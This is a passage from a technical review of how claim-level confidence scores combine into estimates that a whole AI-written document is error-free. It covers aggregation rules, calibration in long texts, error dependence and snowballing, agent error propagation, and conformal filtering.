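| Rule | Uniform | Uneven | What it estimates, if claim scores are calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.90 | Expected factual precision |
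| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.09 | The chance that the weakest claim is true |
| Product | 0.35 | 0.08 | The chance of no errors, if claims are independent |
| Geometric mean | 0.90 | 0.78 | No standard quantity |
| Importance-weighted mean | 0.90 | 0.71 | Expected precision, weighted by importance |
| Cluster-weighted mean (AGSC) | 0.90 | 0.90 | Expected precision of the claims it keeps |
| Model trained on document labels | 0.53 | 0.22 | Whatever the labels record |

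The two documents have the same mean score and the same expected precision, with one false claim expected in each. But the any-error probability is 65% for the uniform document and 92% for the uneven one. The uneven document is also much easier to repair. If an editor checks and corrects its weakest claim, the any-error probability falls to 9%, while correcting one claim in the uniform document lowers it only to 61%.

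The minimum claim score is an upper limit on the chance that a document has no errors, because the document can't be error-free unless its weakest claim is true. As an estimate of that chance, the minimum can be far too optimistic. In the uniform document, the minimum is 0.90, while the chance of no errors is 0.35.

The product rule depends on calibrated scores more than any other rule does. If none of the resampled answers mentions a claim, counting gives that claim a score of 0, which makes the whole document's product 0, even if the claim is true but obscure. If every claim appears in every resampled answer, the product is 1, which implies that the document certainly has no errors. A developer has to convert raw scores into realistic probabilities before multiplying them.

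In the table, the importance-weighted mean counts the doubtful claim four times as much as each of the others. If it counted a quarter as much, the score would be 0.97. The weights can matter more than the claim scores, so someone has to justify the weights. If they represent the loss from each error, subtracting the score from 1 and multiplying by the total weight gives the expected loss.

Bouchard and colleagues compared several rules for combining claim scores on real documents. They judged each rule by its correlation with the average claim label, which is what the mean estimates. The mean did best overall, though the geometric mean and an average that weights claims by rank beat it in roughly a fifth of cases. Using the minimum lowered correlations by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. The result is good evidence for using the mean to predict precision, but it doesn't show which rule best detects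 a document containing an error.

### Cluster weights that cancel

*AGSC* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) is designed to keep minor or off-topic passages from dominating a document score. It sorts the text into topics, and a passage can belong partly to several. It then averages the uncertainty within each topic and weights each topic by how much of the document belongs to it.

In the paper's formulas, U(h) is the uncertainty of passage *h*, γₕₖ is the share of that passage belonging to topic *k*, and Mₖ is the sum of those shares. With n passages:

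Document uncertainty = Σₖ (Mₖ / n) × (1 / Mₖ) × Σₕ γₕₖ U(h) = (1/n) × Σₕ U(h)

The Mₖ terms cancel, and each passage's shares add up to 1, so the result is the plain mean. Suppose one topic in the uneven document contains eight strong claims and the other contains the remaining strong claim and the doubtful one. The topic averages are 0.99 and 0.54, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the total is again 0.90.

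Luo and colleagues nevertheless report that the clustering helps. For LongFact answers by GPT-4.1-mini, the correlation between uncertainty and FActScore (more negative is better) was −0.370 with clustering, −0.204 without it, and −0.229 with a method that assigns each passage to just one topic. By the published formulas, all three correlations should be identical, so the code must do something that the formulas leave out. Until someone finds out what, these figures are weak evidence for weighting by topic.

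AGSC's other idea has clearer support. When the resampled answers are mostly neutral about a sentence, AGSC skips the sentence if the probabilities of entailment and contradiction are within 0.1 of each other, and otherwise splits it into claims. Without this step, the correlation on biographies weakened from −0.708 to −0.512. AGSC also took about 60% less time than a method that splits every sentence.

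Skipping neutral claims is risky for anyone who wants to detect every error. A made-up detail that no other answer mentions can look neutral, and AGSC may then leave it out of the score. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this risk, particularly for medical or legal texts.

### Learning from document labels

A developer can use documents labeled as containing an error or not to learn how errors combine, instead of assuming it. The trained model in the table of rules simply raises the product of the claim scores to the power that best fits these labels. An illustrative power of 0.6 turns a product of 0.35 into 0.53 and one of 0.08 into 0.22. A power below 1 is appropriate if errors tend to occur together, because more documents are then free of errors than the product implies.

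Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, used whole-response labels to train claim scores. Their 4-billion-parameter model solved mathematics problems and stated a confidence for each step, but the labels recorded only whether the final answer was right. During training, they combined the step confidences by taking their product or minimum and compared the result with the label.

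Training on the product can distort the individual scores. Ten steps at 80% confidence each give a product of 11%. Suppose half of such solutions are right, because a model that gets one step right usually gets the others right too. Training will then raise each step's confidence to about 93% to bring the product to 50%, which makes the document score correct but the step scores too high.

A trained rule also needs enough labels. Bakman and colleagues combined 19 uncertainty scores for each short answer, using 100 labelled examples, and measured how well the result ranked answers on a scale from 0 (random) to 1 (perfect). For GPT-4o-mini on trivia questions, the best single method scored 0.77. A plain average of all the scores, after putting them on the same scale, scored 0.83, while a decision tree scored only 0.47. They combined methods rather than claims, but fitting a complicated rule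 to a few examples carries the same risk when combining claims.

### Small calibration errors in long documents

Suppose a report has 40 claims, each with an estimated 2% chance of being false, when the true chance is 3%. An error of one percentage point would be an excellent result for any method in this section. Yet if the claims are independent, the true probability that at least one is false is 1 − 0.97^40, or 70%, while the estimates give 55%.

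| True chance that a claim is false | 10 claims | 40 claims | 200 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, as estimated | 18% | 55% | 98% |
| 3% | 26% | 70% | Over 99% |
| 5% | 40% | 87% | Over 99% |
| 12% | 72% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The last row is for claim scores that are ten points too high, which is about the size of the smallest ECE for entailment in the comparison by Bouchard and colleagues. The expected number of false claims in the 40-claim report would then be 4.8 instead of 0.8.

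Miscalibration does more harm in longer documents because each claim adds some error. If the scores for *n* claims are too high by an average of *d*, the true chance of an error-free document is roughly the reported chance multiplied by e^(−nd). For 40 claims with scores that average one percentage point too high, the multiplier is 0.67. Errors in opposite directions largely cancel, so a consistent bias does more harm than scatter. ECE doesn't distinguish bias from scatter because it ignores the direction of each error.

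For a 40-claim report, the multiplier stays above 0.9 only if the bias is at most about a quarter of a percentage point. To measure a 2% error rate that precisely, with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 12,000 independent labelled claims with similar scores. The labels would also have to be almost perfect, because a checker that wrongly rejected 1% of true claims would introduce an error larger than the bias the developer is trying to detect.

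Claim scores that are well calibrated on one kind of material may not be on another. Abbasli and colleagues reduced the ECE of GPT-4o's claim scores to 0.006 on trivia questions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, the ECE was 0.412 because GPT-4o was confident about false claims. Both sets call for short answers. Even an ECE of 0.006 would leave some uncertainty about a long document's reliability. If that error were all overconfidence, the any-error probability of the 40-claim report would be 65%.

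### Why correlation with precision is not enough

A document score can correlate well with precision and still give useless any-error probabilities, because correlation does not depend on scale. Lowering every claim score by 0.05 would not change the correlation between the mean score and precision. But for a document with 40 claims, lowering each score from 0.98 to 0.93 raises the any-error probability from 55% to 95%.

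Reported correlations also leave too much variation in precision unexplained to distinguish a document with no errors from one with a single error. Suppose the precision of a model's documents has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and the score's correlation with precision is 0.73, the entailment result for Gemini-2.5-Flash biographies. Predictions of precision from the score would then typically be off by about 10 points, while one error in a 40-claim document lowers precision by only 2.5 points.

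Most of the Gemini-2.5-Flash biographies probably contain errors, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between poor biographies and fairly good ones. It provides little evidence about distinguishing fairly good biographies from flawless ones, which is necessary for estimating the probability that a document contains any error.

A direct test would need a set of documents that includes a fair number with no errors. Researchers would group the documents by their predicted probability of containing at least one error, then count how many in each group do. Neither Bouchard and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues report such a count.

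## Dependence between claims

The 55% chance that a 40-claim report contains an error was calculated by treating the claims as independent. If they are dependent, the true chance can be far from 55%, even if every claim score is perfectly calibrated.

### Where dependence comes from

Sometimes one claim is inferred from another. If a biography says *Nineteen Eighty-Four* was published in 1948 and infers that Orwell lived for about two years afterward, the wrong date makes the second claim wrong too. An editor can fix both by correcting the date and recalculating the interval.

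A model can also write later claims to fit an earlier mistake. For example, Llama-3.3-70B wrongly called Rory Byrne an architect, then invented a firm and awards to match. The firm and awards don't follow logically from the wrong profession, so correcting the profession leaves them in the text.

Errors can share a cause without influencing one another. A model with little information about an obscure person will probably get several facts wrong, whatever order it states them in. If a report takes ten figures from one unreliable website, all ten may be wrong.

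Errors in claim scores can also be correlated within a document. Suppose software gives every claim a 2% chance of being false, but the true chance is 1% in half of the documents and 3% in the rest. For a document with 40 claims, the software reports a 55% chance of at least one false claim, but the true chance is 33% in the safer documents and 70% in the riskier ones. If the same scoring errors were scattered randomly among the claims in each document, they would mostly cancel out and 55% would be about right.

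Only dependence that remains after taking the claim scores into account distorts the estimated probability that a document contains any error. For example, software might give each claim about an obscure person a 20% risk of error and each claim about a famous person a 1% risk. Errors would cluster in the biographies of obscure people, but multiplying the probabilities that each claim in a biography is correct could still give the right probability that the biography has no errors.

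### One error rate, many answers

For two claims with the same error rate, the correlation between their errors is the chance that one is false when the other is false, minus the chance that it is false when the other is true. With a 2% error rate and a correlation of 0.1, those chances are 11.8% and 1.8%.

Without any assumption about dependence, the probability that the 40-claim report contains at least one error can be anywhere from 2% to 80%. The probability is lowest when all 40 claims are false in the same 2% of reports and true in the rest, which makes it equal to the risk of a single claim. It is highest when no report contains more than one false claim, which makes it equal to the sum of the risks, 40 × 2%.

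In a chain, each claim depends only on the one before it. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.1, a claim that follows a true claim has a 1.8% chance of being false. The report has no errors if its opening claim is true and each of the other 39 is true after a true one:

Any-error probability = 1 − 0.98 × 0.982^39 = 52%

A shared cause works differently. In the beta-binomial model, each report has its own error rate, and its claims are independent once that rate is fixed. The rates follow a beta distribution, whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. The average rate is a / (a + b), and the correlation between any two claims in a report is 1 / (a + b + 1). An average of 2% and a correlation of 0.1 give a = 0.18 and b = 8.82, so:

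Any-error probability = 1 − (8.82/9) × (9.82/10) × … × (47.82/48) = 27%

Each of the 40 fractions is the chance that a claim is true if all the earlier ones are. The fractions rise from 98% to 99.6% because a run of true claims is evidence that the report is a good one.

In this model, half of the reports have an error rate below about 0.2%. The 5% or 6% with rates above 10% contain almost half of all the false claims.

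Inferred claims can produce yet another pattern. Suppose the report consists of eight findings, each with four claims that follow from it, and all five claims in a group are either true or false together. There are then only eight independent chances of an error:

Any-error probability = 1 − 0.98^8 = 15%

The next table compares these patterns. The average number of false claims in a report with an error is the expected number over all reports (0.8) divided by the any-error probability.

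| Pattern | Average correlation over all pairs | Any-error probability | False claims in a report with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never more than one error per report | −0.02 | 80% | 1.0 |
| Independent claims | 0 | 55% | 1.4 |
| Chain, 0.1 between neighbours | Under 0.01 | 52% | 1.5 |
| Shared cause, 0.1 between all pairs | 0.10 | 27% | 3.0 |
| Eight groups of five | 0.10 | 15% | 5.4 |
| All 40 claims true or false together | 1 | 2% | 40 |

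The kind of dependence matters as much as its size. A correlation of 0.1 barely changes the probability of at least one error in a chain but halves it under a shared cause, because a chain of 40 claims has only 39 neighbouring pairs, while a shared cause correlates all 780 pairs. Neighbours in a chain would need a correlation of about 0.62 to bring the probability down to 27%. The average correlation over all pairs doesn't determine the probability either, since the shared cause and the eight groups have the same average but different probabilities.

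Expected precision is 98% in every row, but the chance of finding further errors differs. Of the reports that contain an error, 34% contain another one if claims are independent, compared with 59% under the shared cause. An editor who finds one mistake therefore has good reason to keep looking if errors share a cause.

### Snowballing

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) introduced the term snowballing for false claims that a model makes to support an earlier mistake. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions. One set asked whether a number is prime, another whether a US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and the third whether a list of flights connects two cities.

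ChatGPT and GPT-4 opened with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, before doing any of the necessary reasoning. ChatGPT answered only 40% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 only 17%. When asked in a new session about each false claim from its own explanations, ChatGPT identified 67% of them as wrong, and GPT-4 identified 87%. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but when asked separately, it answered that 13 is not a factor.

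The test shows that a model can state something false that it would reject in isolation, but it can't estimate how often this happens, because the questions almost guarantee it. Every number in the prime set was prime and the correct answer to every other question was "no", so a model that answered wrongly needed a false claim to justify its answer. Asking the models to reason before answering removed all errors on the senator questions and most errors on the other sets. But when GPT-4 still failed, its reasoning contained a snowballed claim about 95% of the time. Zhang and colleagues expected the same effect in open-ended writing but didn't test it.

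Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) tested a different explanation in *From Architecture to Output*. They collected 111 answers in which one of three models got an obscure fact wrong and then built on it. They replaced the wrong fact with the correct one and had the model continue from there. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

But replacing the wrong fact with a different wrong fact worked just as well. Among the 97 answers that the model continued in both conditions, 55% had no later errors after the correct fact and 61% had none after the new wrong one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers asked for the fact on its own, the models got it right in only 2 of 111 cases. The models had learned little about the subject and generated details to fit the preceding text, whereas GPT-4 had the relevant knowledge about prime numbers but did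 not use it.

The drop to 48.1% probably overstates the effect of the first mistake. Sadi and colleagues selected answers that already contained a claim built on that mistake, so almost any fresh continuation would have looked better. Two thirds of the answers also came from one model with 7 billion parameters.

When errors spread, they may affect more than the next claim. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* describes experiments on tasks with one exact answer, such as multiplying matrices. The researchers planted errors in the earlier part of an answer and measured the accuracy of what followed. That accuracy depended more on the overall share of correct material so far than on whether the immediately preceding material was correct. A model in which each claim depends only on the one before it would fit such a process poorly, because each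 error raises the risk for everything after it.

### Biographies and summaries

Two studies of ordinary prose found little sign of snowballing. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (May 2025) covers GPT-4o's biographies of 183 people. The researchers wrote each biography as a series, with xₜ equal to 1 if claim *t* was unsupported and 0 if it was supported. They then measured the correlation between claims *k* places apart:

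rₖ = Σ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊ₖ − x̄) / Σ (xₜ − x̄)²

Here x̄ is the biography's own error rate. In a ten-claim biography with two errors, r₁ is 0.35 if the errors are side by side in the middle and about −0.28 if they are far apart.

The average correlation was about 0.1 between neighbouring claims and close to zero between claims further apart. A chain with a correlation of 0.1 has the same pattern, so these results suggest snowballing would have only a small effect on the probability of at least one error.

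However, the formula can't detect a shared cause. It subtracts each biography's own error rate, which removes the differences between biographies with many errors and those with few. A set of biographies could therefore follow the shared-cause model exactly and still give a result near zero. The formula is also undefined for a biography with no errors.

The researchers also planted an error in the opening sentence of each biography, such as a wrong date of birth for Harrison Ford, and had GPT-4o write the rest. The precision of the next sentence fell from 92.0% to 91.5%, and that of all the later text rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%. A wrong date of birth is a mild test, though, because few other facts about an actor depend on it, and a wrong profession might have lowered precision more.

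Precision still fell as biographies got longer, from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. The researchers attribute this to the model running out of facts it can recall reliably. A 200-word section on a person's career was about as accurate after 100 words on another topic as after 400. But the model was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points more accurate when it wrote 200 words on each of two topics than 400 words on one. Errors therefore become more common towards the end of a text without causing one another. This creates some correlation between neighbouring claims, because claims near the end are all more likely to be wrong.

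Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* that the dependence between sentences in a summary is weak. Two graduate students labelled 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries by models including GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and the small Qwen3-8B. About 15% of the sentences contradicted the source or added something that neither the source nor outside knowledge supported. The researchers then estimated how the label of one sentence affects the probabilities of each label for the next. The 95% confidence intervals for these probabilities overlapped whatever the earlier label was, and the same was true for sentences two, three and four places apart.

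A small effect could still go undetected in their data. The summaries average five sentences, which gives about 1,630 neighbouring pairs, and roughly 245 of these start with an unfaithful sentence. An error rate estimated from 245 sentences has a margin of about plus or minus 4.5 percentage points, and the researchers split those sentences into finer classes. Their result makes a correlation well above 0.1 unlikely but doesn't rule out one of 0.05. Errors are also less likely to snowball in summaries, since the model has the source text and can draw on a different part of it for each sentence.

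*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (October 2025) reports that when models were asked for several facts in one response, consecutive errors lowered accuracy on the next fact. A run of errors may also just mean that the subject is hard.

### Follow-on errors in larger models

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for dependence. Four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, answered open-ended factual prompts on 401 topics. A Claude model with web search labelled each claim as supported or unsupported. Chakrabarti compared the error rate after an unsupported claim with the rate after a supported one.

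In the full sample, the ratio between these rates rose from 1.28 for the smallest model to 2.85 for the largest. Topic difficulty accounts for part of that, since an unsupported claim is a sign that the model doesn't know the subject. To reduce this effect, Chakrabarti kept only mixed responses, which contain at least one claim of each kind. The first four columns below are Chakrabarti's results for those responses, and the last is calculated from them.

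| Parameters | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 points |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 points |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 points |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 points |

The ratio rises with each increase in model size, and Chakrabarti concludes that snowballing gets worse as models grow. But the difference, which is roughly the correlation, stays the same from 1.7 billion parameters upwards. Over that range, the ratio rises because larger models make fewer errors after supported claims, so the same difference is divided by a smaller number.

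The choice of measure matters when someone applies these results to a more accurate model. In a chain of 40 claims with a 2% error rate, a ratio of 1.71 would give a 55% probability of at least one error, almost exactly the figure for independent claims, while a correlation of 0.21 would give 47%. The study does not show which measure would stay constant as errors become rare.

Keeping only mixed responses also controls poorly for difficulty. A response with one unsupported claim in ten and a response with nine in ten both count as mixed, and most of the neighbouring errors will come from the second.

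Chakrabarti also fitted a statistical model that gives each response its own baseline error rate, which indicates roughly how large the shared cause is. For the 8-billion-parameter model, these baselines have a standard deviation of 1.19 on the log-odds scale. At that model's error rate, this corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.2 between any two claims in the same response. The two error rates differed by 42 points in the full sample, so differences between responses could account for about half of that gap. Some of the rest may come from splitting sentences into claims, since a sentence about an invented film could yield a false title, year and director in a row.

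Chakrabarti also tried to interrupt the process by using a larger model to adjust the original model's choice of words between two consecutive unsupported claims. This prevented 21% to 60% of the follow-on errors, depending on the model and the strength of the adjustment. But Chakrabarti had selected only cases in which the next claim was unsupported, so any change to the text could only lower the failure rate from 100%. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the adjustment prevented 33% to 39% of the errors, while half of the claims that follow an unsupported claim in mixed responses are supported even without the adjustment. Reusing the same random numbers in both versions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

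### When scores miss the follow-on errors

Chakrabarti's results on semantic entropy are directly relevant to document scores. The software compared each unsupported claim with 25 new answers to the same prompt and sorted those answers by whether they supported, contradicted or didn't address the claim.

Unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim had 28% to 34% lower average entropy than the claims that started the runs. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the average fell from 0.255 to 0.167. Across the four models, there were 10,900 of these follow-on errors and 2,858 initial errors. A detector that flags high entropy would therefore be weakest on the largest group of errors.

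Chakrabarti attributes the drop to the model becoming confident in its own mistake, but that doesn't fully explain it, because the 25 new answers start from the prompt and don't contain the mistake. Follow-on errors may instead be more obscure details that hardly any of the new answers mention. If nearly all the answers fall into the "doesn't address it" group, entropy is low even though nothing supports the claim. An entailment score would rate the same claim as doubtful, because answers that don't mention a claim lower its score. The weakness may therefore be specific to this version of semantic entropy rather than common to all resampling methods.

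If claim scores miss errors that follow from earlier ones, a document with a run of false claims will get too high a reliability score. Averaging the claim scores doesn't help, because the scoring errors are all in the same direction and don't cancel out.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies measured different things, so the next table puts their results on one scale, the error rate after a bad claim or sentence minus the error rate after a good one. This difference is close to the correlation.

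| Study | Text | Share of errors | Allowance for differences between documents | Dependence between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length | GPT-4o biographies | 6% to 10% | Subtracts each document's error rate | About 0.1 |
| Ding and colleagues | Summaries by several models | 15% | None within a model | Too weak to detect |
| Chakrabarti, all responses | Open-ended answers by small models | 35% to 63% | None | 0.21 to 0.42 |
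| Chakrabarti, mixed responses | The same answers | Not reported | Drops responses with only one kind of claim | 0.06 to 0.21 |

Controls for difficulty explain much of the disagreement. Chakrabarti's figures fall by half or more when the easiest and hardest responses are left out. They would probably fall further if each response's own error rate were subtracted, as in the study of GPT-4o's biographies.

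The dependence between claims probably also varies with the type of text. A summary can draw each sentence from the source, and a biography can move from one well-known fact to another. A small model writing about a subject it has little information about has to make up one claim after another. The yes/no questions that Zhang and colleagues used are an extreme case, because the explanation's only purpose is to support the answer.

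Model size explains less of the dependence between claims than Chakrabarti's title suggests. GPT-4o is stronger than any of the four Qwen3 models, yet its biographies showed weaker dependence. The prompts, checkers and formulas also differed, so this result can't be attributed to the models alone. Testing the effect of size would require running a large and a small model on the same prompts and measuring both with the same formula.

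The shared cause matters more for a document score than snowballing does. At a 2% error rate, a correlation of 0.1 between neighbouring claims changes the probability that the document contains any error by about three percentage points, while the same correlation between all pairs of claims changes it by 28. None of these studies measured how much errors cluster by document in long reports from current models, where errors are much rarer than in Chakrabarti's samples.

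### Errors that agents inherit

Agents are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, such as searching, calculating and writing a report. Later steps use the results of earlier ones, so one mistake can affect several findings. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) traced false claims through every step of several research agents' work. It linked two errors if the earlier claim implied the later one or if the agent had acted on the earlier claim. In the Gemini and OpenAI systems, more than 57% of the errors linked to later ones occurred early in the process. The links show only possible dependence, since an agent could have made both errors for the same reason.

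Kłeczek, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured inherited errors more directly in *AvalancheBench*, a data analysis test from the software company Snowflake. An agent receives tables, images and documents about a fictional business and must answer a list of questions in one report. The three tasks contain 58 questions in total. Because the researchers generated the data, they know the right answers and which questions build on others.

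The researchers examined four combinations of model and agent software, running each task three times. Of the 696 answers, 252 did not get full marks, and they traced each of these failures to its origin.

| Type of failure | Share of failures | Share of lost points |
|---|---|---|
| Independent: affects no other question | 59.9% | 57.8% |
| Root: other questions fail by reusing its result | 13.5% | 13.3% |
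| Inherited from a question it properly builds on | 26.2% | 28.5% |
| Caused by reusing an unrelated result | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Each root error led to about two more failed questions on average. The 252 failures came from about 185 separate mistakes, so counting wrong answers overstates how careless the agents were, although the user still gets 252 flawed answers.

One travel task required grouping advertising images by what they showed. One agent looked at a single image, wrote twelve generic labels and sorted all the images under them. It found at most four of the six true groups. It also failed four later questions, on audience segments, budgets and creative strategy, that used the same groups.

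Depending on the task and the agent, roughly 30% to 65% of the questions that relied on a faulty result failed because of it. In other cases, the agent avoided the error by using only the correct part of the result or by working out what it needed again from scratch.

A system with more independent errors can produce the better report. On the travel task, Snowflake's own agent lost 30% of the available points to independent failures when it ran on GPT 5.6 Sol, while OpenAI's Codex lost 23% with the same model. Snowflake's agent lost no other points because it made no root errors, but Codex did make them and lost 41% in total. Kłeczek and colleagues suggest that agents should spend extra effort on results that many questions depend on.

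These rates probably don't apply to ordinary reports, because the researchers designed the questions to share results and scored whole answers rather than single claims. But the test does show that the grouped pattern occurs in real work, where several findings depend on one earlier result. If software records which results each finding uses, it can identify the groups before anyone knows which claims are false. Some methods for filtering claims already represent these links as a graph.

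### Estimating dependence from labelled documents

A developer can measure dependence with a set of documents in which people have labelled every claim. The simplest check compares the share of documents that contain an error with the share expected if errors were independent. If 27% of 40-claim reports contain an error but the claim scores imply 55% under independence, either the errors cluster or the scores are too pessimistic. The developer can tell which by comparing the total number of false claims with the predicted total, because clustering doesn't change the expected total.

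The number of false claims per document also gives an estimate of the correlation. If every document has n claims with an error rate of e, and V is the variance of the number of false claims:

Average correlation = (V / (n × e × (1 − e)) − 1) / (n − 1)

If a document has 40 independent claims, each with a 2% chance of being wrong, the variance in its number of errors would be 0.78. If the observed variance across such documents is 3.84, it is 4.9 times as large, and the average correlation between errors in two claims is (4.9 − 1) / (40 − 1), or 0.1.

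Real documents differ in length and their claims differ in risk, so a better method starts from the claim scores. For each claim, the developer subtracts the predicted chance of an error from 1 if the claim is false, or from 0 if it is true. The developer then multiplies these differences for every pair of claims in a document, averages the products and divides by the average squared difference. The result is the correlation between errors that the scores have not captured.

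The developer can identify the kind of dependence by repeating the calculation for claims one place apart, two places apart and so on. The correlation fades quickly with distance if the errors form a chain, but stays level if they have a shared cause. The developer must not subtract each document's own error rate, because that would hide a shared cause. The next table shows the expected number of pairs of false claims in 100 reports, with 40 claims per report and a 2% error rate.

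| Pattern | Neighbouring pairs, both false | All pairs, both false |
|---|---|---|
| Independent claims | 1.6 | 31 |
| Chain, 0.1 between neighbours | 9.2 | 40 |
| Shared cause, 0.1 between all pairs | 9.2 | 184 |

Comparing all pairs of claims can distinguish a chain from a shared cause, but comparing only neighbouring pairs can't. For groups of inferred claims, the developer has to mark which claims build on which and compare linked pairs with unlinked ones, because a finding and the claims that follow from it may be pages apart.

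The number of labelled reports needed depends on the size of the difference to be detected. About 25 are usually enough to tell an any-error probability of 27% from one of 55%. Telling 52% from 55% takes about 1,400, but a difference that small would rarely change a decision. With 300 reports, the developer would know the overall any-error rate to within five or six percentage points. Checking calibration to the same precision in each of five bands of document scores would take about 1,500.

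Estimating the correlation takes more documents than the simple comparison does. Under the shared-cause model, only five or six of 100 reports would have error rates above 10%, and those few would largely determine the estimate. Several hundred reports is a more realistic minimum.

Labelling more claims in the same documents is a poor substitute for labelling more documents. If the correlation between every pair of claims in a report is 0.1, 40 claims from one report give about as much information about the average error rate as eight independent claims. Measuring a 2% error rate to within a quarter of a percentage point would take 12,000 claims, or 300 such reports, if all the claims were independent. With this correlation, it takes nearly 1,500 reports.

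Ruling out rare errors is harder still. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates for safety tests that if something happens in 1% of trials, it takes 299 independent trials to bring the chance of missing it altogether below 5%. An organisation that wants to show that fewer than 1% of its reports contain a serious error would therefore have to label 299 reports and find no serious errors. The reports would also have to be independent, because 300 reports on the same few subjects, or from the same few sources, would provide much less evidence.

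A checker's errors can also be dependent. If a search fails to find the right page about a person, the checker may reject every true claim that relies on that page, and the document will seem to contain a cluster of errors. A developer who uses labels from an automated checker should have people recheck the documents with the most flagged claims, since a few of those documents can determine the estimate.

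## Guarantees for whole documents through conformal filtering

Multiplying claim scores gives a misleading probability that a document has no errors if the scores are slightly biased or the claims are dependent. Conformal filtering avoids both problems by using whole labelled documents to set a score threshold. It deletes claims that score below the threshold from new documents, which limits how many documents will still contain a false claim. It often deletes most of the true claims as well.

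### Setting the threshold

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapted the method from conformal prediction, a general technique for attaching error guarantees to a model's output. A developer needs *n* documents with a score and a label for every claim. The developer also chooses a tolerated rate α, the largest acceptable share of filtered documents that still contain a false claim. The procedure has four steps:

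1. For each labelled document, record V, the highest score of any false claim in it. If the document has no false claims, V is minus infinity.
2. Sort the *n* values of V from smallest to largest.
3. Set the threshold at the *k*-th smallest value, where *k* is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
4. In each new document, delete every claim that scores at or below the threshold.

Suppose a developer has nine labelled documents and tolerates a rate of 20%. The values below are invented.

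| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | No false claims | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.88 |

Here *k* is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth smallest value, 0.71. In the Orwell biography, five claims score 0.9 and three score 0.6. The filter deletes the three at 0.6, which are the false claim about the publication date and two true claims about Burma and the bullet in the throat. The five remaining claims are all true.

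At a tolerated rate of 10%, the threshold would be the ninth value, 0.88. At 5%, *k* would be 10, but there are only nine values, so the filter would have to delete everything. A 5% rate requires at least 19 labelled documents, and a 1% rate requires at least 99.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes that the nine labelled documents and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which the ten could have arrived was equally likely. Documents sampled at random from the same stream of requests meet this condition. The new document has its own V, although nobody knows it. If no two of the ten values are equal, the argument is short:

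- The new document's V is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10 among the ten values.
- If its rank is 8 or less, at most seven of the labelled values are smaller, so V is below the threshold.
- Every false claim in the new document then scores below the threshold, and the filter deletes them all.

The chance of this is 8/10, or 80%. In general it is k / (n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Ties can only raise the chance. If most documents have no false claims before filtering, the threshold may be minus infinity. The filter then deletes nothing, and the success rate can be well above the target.

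The proof doesn't require claims within a document to be independent, because each document contributes a single number, V, and the proof never multiplies the probabilities of separate claims. The scores don't have to be calibrated either. The guarantee would hold even if they were random, though the filter would then delete far more true claims.

Dependence still affects how much the filter must remove. Of the 40-claim reports in the earlier examples, 55% contain an error if claims are independent and 27% if errors share a cause. To lower that share to 20%, the filter must remove every error from 35 of every 55 faulty reports in the first case, but from only 7 of every 27 in the second. The faulty reports in the second case are harder to correct, though, because they average three false claims instead of 1.4.

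The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of labelled documents the developer might have drawn. With nine documents per set, the threshold's true success rate varies between sets with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points around 80%, and about one threshold in five leaves an error in more than 30% of new documents. With 99 labelled documents, the standard deviation falls to 4 points.

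### Limits of the guarantee

The 80% rate applies to the whole stream of documents, so a reader can't conclude that a particular filtered document has an 80% chance of being correct. If half the documents are about famous people and half are about obscure ones, the filter could succeed on 95% of the first group and 65% of the second and still average 80%.

An empty document counts as a success because it contains no false claims, so a filter that deleted everything from a random 80% of documents and nothing from the rest would satisfy the guarantee but be useless.

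The guarantee also depends on accurate labels. If a checker misses some false claims, V is too low for the documents that contain them, and the filter may let similar errors through. If the checker rejects true claims, V is too high and the filter deletes more than necessary. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled their documents themselves after finding extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies.

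The proof covers a list of claims, but readers usually want prose. A language model typically turns the claims that remain after filtering back into text, and the guarantee holds for that text only if the model doesn't add or change any claims.

### How much text survives

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets. They scored each claim by how many of five resampled answers contained it. For biographies, filtering raised the share of error-free answers from about 25% to 80% and removed around half of the claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, it raised the share by about 15 points and removed a quarter of the claims. For mathematics problems, it produced a similar gain and removed only about 10% of the claims.

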